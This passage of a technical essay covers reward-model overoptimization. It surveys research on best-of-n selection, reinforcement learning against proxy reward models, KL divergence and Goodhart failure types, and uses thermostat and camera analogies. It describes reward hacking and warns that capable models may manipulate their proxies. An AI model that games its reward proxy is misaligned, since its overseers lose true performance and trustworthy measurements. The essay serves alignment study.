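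This matters for language models because developers often train them to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for KL divergence, hoping that the penalty will limit the damage from the reward model's mistakes. Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models had heavy tails. They used each to score 30,000 random strings of text, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores for the chat model's responses looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for unusually high-scoring text. If a model produced the best text they found in 1% of its responses, its KL divergence would be about 13 nats, because that text was so improbable, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A heavy tail would allow enormous gains in reward with little KL divergence.

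These results are reassuring about those two reward models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors and do not prove them. The guarantee for light tails also assumes that error and true score are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

When the proxy's error is not independent of the true score, optimization can leave the true score below where it started. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They proved that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal determines which applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and gives an example in which large errors occur mostly when the true score is low. The true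 score is exponential with mean 1, and when the error is x, the average true score is 2/x. An output whose error is 100 therefore has an average true score of 0.02, close to the minimum of 0. In the photography example, the same would happen if faults occurred mostly when the camera was out of focus.

### The experiment of Gao and colleagues

Measuring overoptimization on real preferences requires many human judgments for each point on the curve. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and treated its score as the true score. They used its preferences between pairs of responses to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model's responses against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

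In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d)

where R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the results well.

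Setting the slope of the best-of-n curve to zero gives α − 2β·d = 0, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β)

The gain returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·ln d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·d

and the gain returns to zero at e times the distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

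Suppose the best-of-n curve for some proxy peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or an n of about 147. Best-of-16 already achieves 90% of the maximum gain, and best-of-1,000 still achieves 95%. The gain falls to 66% of the maximum at n = 60,000 and reaches zero only at about 24 million. Because the peak is broad, the exact choice of n matters less, but the peak is hard to locate from noisy data.

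Both fitted curves eventually fall without limit, but the gold score under best-of-n cannot do so when text length is limited. Once n is large enough that best-of-n always selects the text with the highest possible proxy score, the gold score stops changing. The curves summarise the tested range, and forecasts far beyond it have little support.

Larger proxies had better constants, which changed smoothly with the number of parameters, so results from small proxies helped predict those from larger ones. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers interpreted α as partly reflecting the diluted gain of the noise model, and β as mostly reflecting proxies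 that fail on unfamiliar kinds of response.

### Why KL divergence did not align the two methods

Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to reach similar gains and to begin overoptimizing. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, whereas in reinforcement learning each step changes a model that earlier steps have already changed, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL divergence.

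The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, but reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy for the same gold score and later reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and acted much like stopping early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

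Reinforcement learning is not feedback control in the sense used here. Training uses scores to adjust the model, but it can try many responses to the same prompt and discard them, while a thermostat can't go back and try a different action under the same conditions. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well an equivalent n predicts harm from a controller, but it shows that two optimizers acting on the same proxy and the same language model can produce very different true scores at the same KL divergence. There is no reason to expect better agreement between best-of-n selection and feedback control.

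In the same work, the researchers also calculated how much refreshing the proxy would help. If developers divide training into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the reinforcement-learning curve implies an extra gain of β·d·ln k. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of one. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up, which the researchers call simplifying assumptions.

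The gold model is only a stand-in for people. It has the same general design as the proxies and may share some of their mistakes. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what human judges choose and what people want.

### What later experiments added

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. When they allowed a large KL divergence, most models performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

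Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form they had used for best-of-n. The shape of the curve therefore isn't a reliable sign of which method produced it. For models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy in predicting people's choices and the quality of the summaries. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal prediction error (loss) on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well. Together, these results make ordinary accuracy a doubtful substitute for measuring the true score under optimization.

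*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, quantifies the danger of a large n by constructing cases in which a reward model's typical error is ε and best-of-n falls short of a good alternative by at least about ε·√n/6. In these cases, using a hundred times as many candidates makes the minimum shortfall ten times as large. These are worst cases, and an ordinary reward model may do much better.

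Sriraman and Block propose a simple way to stop the damage from growing with n. The selector picks at random from the top 1/M of a large pool instead of keeping the top candidate. This is almost the same as the photographer's fixed bar, and it raises no output's probability by more than a factor of about M, however many candidates the selector draws. In the faulty-camera example, choosing from the top hundredth of a very large pool gives an expected true score of 2.43, slightly above the best that best-of-n can do, although one in ten of the selected shots is faulty. The owner still has to choose M, and choosing from the top thousandth would select almost only faulty shots.

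Soft best-of-n, which gives lower-scoring candidates some chance of winning, also helps when the proxy is poor. Aminian and colleagues used a strong and a weak reward model to select harmless responses to provocative prompts, and another language model judged the results. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and the soft version reduced the decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that accuracy on school mathematics problems similarly rose and then fell as n grew. Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses kept accuracy improving with n.

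*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't derive a law for it, and that most later work takes the reward model as given. Developers still have no established formula for how much optimization a given amount of data can support.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines selection and control in an experiment with a simulated robot arm. The robot repeatedly looks at the scene, samples up to 75 short sequences of movements, and executes the one that a checking program scores highest. The checking program simulates each sequence to predict progress and safety violations. The researchers introduced errors into this program, such as a 10-centimetre uncertainty in the positions of objects or an arm that responds too strongly, but left the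 robot's actual environment unchanged.

Across all 60 task settings, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty checkers and to 49.8% with a perfect one. Violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty checkers and to 4.5% with the perfect one. Selection with a faulty checker therefore still helped on average, but it lost most of the safety benefit that a perfect checker provided. Results got worse in some tasks. In the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. This drop is weak evidence by itself, because it rests on 50 attempts at each setting and the researchers chose this group because it showed the effect.

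The count of unsafe actions that the checker missed is more reliable, because it compares selections from the same saved situations. Even when the selector rejected every action that the checker predicted to be unsafe, the number of unsafe actions it chose rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A stricter filter based on the same predictions could not have caught these actions. Soft selection raised the rate of safe completion by 4 percentage points when the errors were in the arm's predicted movement, but by only about 1 point when they were in object positions. No single setting was best for every kind of error.

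### A thermostat with a biased thermometer

A controller's sensor reading is also a proxy, and a calculation shows how strong control can backfire even with normal, independent errors. Imagine the same thermostat in many houses. Each house has a steady draught that would leave the room off target by an amount d, with variance 4 across houses. Each thermometer has a fixed bias b, with variance 1. The thermostat adjusts the temperature by −K times the reading, where K is its gain, and the room responds at once. If e is the true error, the reading is e + b, and

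e = d − K·(e + b)

Solving for the true error and then for the reading gives

true error = (d − K·b)/(1 + K)

measured error = (d + b)/(1 + K)

so their variances are (4 + K²)/(1 + K)² and 5/(1 + K)². The last column of the table converts the shift in the measured error to an equivalent n.

| Gain K | Measured variance | True variance | Equivalent n of the measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
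| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 15.5 |
| 99 | 0.0005 | 0.98 | 164 |

The measured error falls steadily as the gain K rises, but the true error is smallest at K = 4 and then climbs toward 1. Judged by measured error, the thermostat with K = 99 is far stronger than the one with K = 4, yet it leaves rooms further from the target.

At K = 4 the controller cancels 80% of the error that the thermometer would show with the loop open. The true error accounts for the same share of that reading's variance, 4/(4 + 1), which is the fraction in the proxy-plus-noise formula. A lower gain corrects too little of the draught, and a higher gain copies too much of the thermometer's bias into the room. A best-of-n selector with the same kind of noise never loses true score on average because it only picks the candidate with the highest proxy score, whereas the controller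 sets how far the temperature moves and so can overcorrect.

The harm is limited in this example because even the strongest controller can only bring the reading to zero. The room's temperature is then off by the thermometer's bias, which has variance 1, still better than the variance of 4 without control. If the bias had variance 9, strong control would leave a variance of 9, which is worse than no control. The best gain would then be 0.44, leaving a true variance of 2.77.

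Other faults can remove the limit. If the thermometer is stuck at a reading two degrees below the target, the thermostat adds 2K degrees of heat whatever the room's temperature, so the error grows in proportion to the gain K until the heater reaches its maximum. With the same fault, a controller that keeps increasing the heat as long as it measures an error would reach the maximum at any gain. Delay in the loop can make the system unstable at high gain, even with a perfect thermometer. If the thermometer biases across houses have a tail so heavy that their variance is infinite, the average squared error is infinite at every gain above zero.

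### Which failures each kind of optimizer meets

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sort proxy failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types, which Gao and colleagues also use. Manheim's later series of posts, *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, starts from Demski's distinction between selection and control and applies the four types to both. He argues that regressional and extremal failures are especially dangerous for selection, while causal failures matter more for control. He reasons that a selector can try its options without changing the larger system, whereas a controller has to enter a state to find out what it is like and may not be able to return.

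Regressional failure means that optimizing the proxy also selects for its noise. It affects every best-of-n selector with an imperfect score, though normal, independent noise only reduces the improvement. Manheim expects it to be less common in control because designers usually give a controller a narrow goal that they have already checked. The biased thermometer is a reason for caution, because the same kind of noise makes the true result worse once the controller's gain is too high.

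Extremal failure occurs when optimization reaches outcomes where the usual relation between proxy and true score no longer holds. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better throughout a reward model's training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, but beyond some point extra length adds nothing. A larger n makes a selector more likely to reach such outcomes. A controller can reach them too, for instance by heating a room beyond the range in which its thermometer is accurate.

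Causal failure occurs when an action changes the proxy without correspondingly changing what matters. Suppose a thermometer is just above the heater, so that heating the room by one degree warms the thermometer by ten. When the reading reaches the target, 90% of the room's original error remains. Best-of-n has a milder version. If informative answers tend to be long, a selector that favours length may get longer answers that are no more informative, but drawing and discarding answers doesn't change their source. Manheim gives an exception from rocket design, in which test launches leave so much debris in space that later tests collide with it.

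Adversarial failure requires someone or something to manipulate the proxy. Sellers who know that a shop ranks photographs by sharpness can sharpen theirs artificially, and a tenant who wants more heat can put an ice pack on the thermostat. Gao and colleagues didn't expect such manipulation in their experiment because their models weren't capable of it. They warned that their curves may not hold for models that are.

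One commenter on Manheim's posts doubted that the types, except perhaps the causal one, apply to controllers, but soon partly withdrew the objection. The commenter argued that a selector has an explicit score to compare with the true goal, while a controller's goal is only an observer's interpretation of its behaviour. For a thermostat with a known sensor and purpose, the comparison is straightforward because the reading is the proxy and the temperature where people sit is the true score. The objection is stronger for controllers like the plants in Demski's essay, where nobody can point to a single reading that the system keeps on target.

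### Finding the peak

The tester can't find where the true score peaks from the strength of the optimization alone, and so needs a second measure that the optimizer never uses. This could be the judgment of people who see the photographs at full size or, for a thermostat, an accurate thermometer beside the sofa. If the second measure shares the proxy's errors, as two reward models trained on the same data may, the true score will seem to keep rising after it has begun to fall.

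For best-of-n, the tester draws a large pool of candidates and scores them all with the proxy. The weighted average over subsets from *WebGPT* then estimates the winner's average proxy score and average true score for many values of n. When n is large, only candidates near the top need careful human judgment. For best-of-64 from a pool of 512, for example, the top 50 have more than 99% of the weight.

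Judging randomly chosen outputs is much less informative than judging best-of-n winners. In the faulty-camera example, 100 random shots have a 10% chance of including a faulty one, while 20 winners of separate best-of-256 rounds have a chance of over 99%.

The tester then plots the true score against the proxy score, marking each point with its n, and looks for the place where the curve stops rising. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turn this search into an equation. If u is the winner's proxy percentile, the average true score is at a turning point when

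average of [true score × (1/n + ln u)] = 0

with the average taken over winners. Since ln u averages −1/n for best-of-n, this means that the true score and ln u are uncorrelated among winners. If the correlation is positive, a larger n will raise the true score, and if it is negative, a smaller n is better. The researchers' program, HedgeTune, solves this equation or a similar one for soft best-of-n, using a set of outputs with both scores. In a test where they made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, soft selection tuned in this way achieved about 10% more true score than ordinary best-of-n from an n of about 50 upward.

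As n grows, the average true score under best-of-n can change direction more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that any bounded true score does so at most once. Suppose the true score is 1 between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of the proxy and above the 99.9999th, and 0 everywhere else. Best-of-n then averages 0.95 at n = 50, 0.01 at n = 5,000 and 0.99 at n = 5 million. A solution to the equation could therefore be a low point or a minor peak, so the tester should look at the whole curve. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true score rises and then falls only once as the proxy percentile increases.

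Measurement noise also makes the highest point on the curve look better than it is, just as it does for a best-of-n winner. A fresh set of outputs gives a less biased estimate of the true score at the chosen n. The smallest n whose estimated true score is within one standard error of the highest is a sensible choice. Because the peaks are often broad, choosing it usually lowers the true score only slightly, and it reduces exposure to rare errors that the test missed.

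For a controller, the tester tries a series of gain levels in randomly ordered blocks and records the squared error from the controller's sensor and the independent one. The tester should choose the gain with the least error on the independent sensor, provided the loop has enough margin against instability. In a house, the tester can raise the gain gradually and lower it again if the room temperature gets worse. If a mistake could be irreversible, the tester should start in a simulator, although the simulator is another proxy whose errors need checking.

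The peak can move when conditions change. A new camera changes the source, a retrained reward model changes the proxy, and colder weather changes the disturbances. In the thermostat example, doubling the typical draught raises its variance to 16 and moves the best gain from 4 to 16. Doubling the typical bias instead lowers the best gain from 4 to 1.
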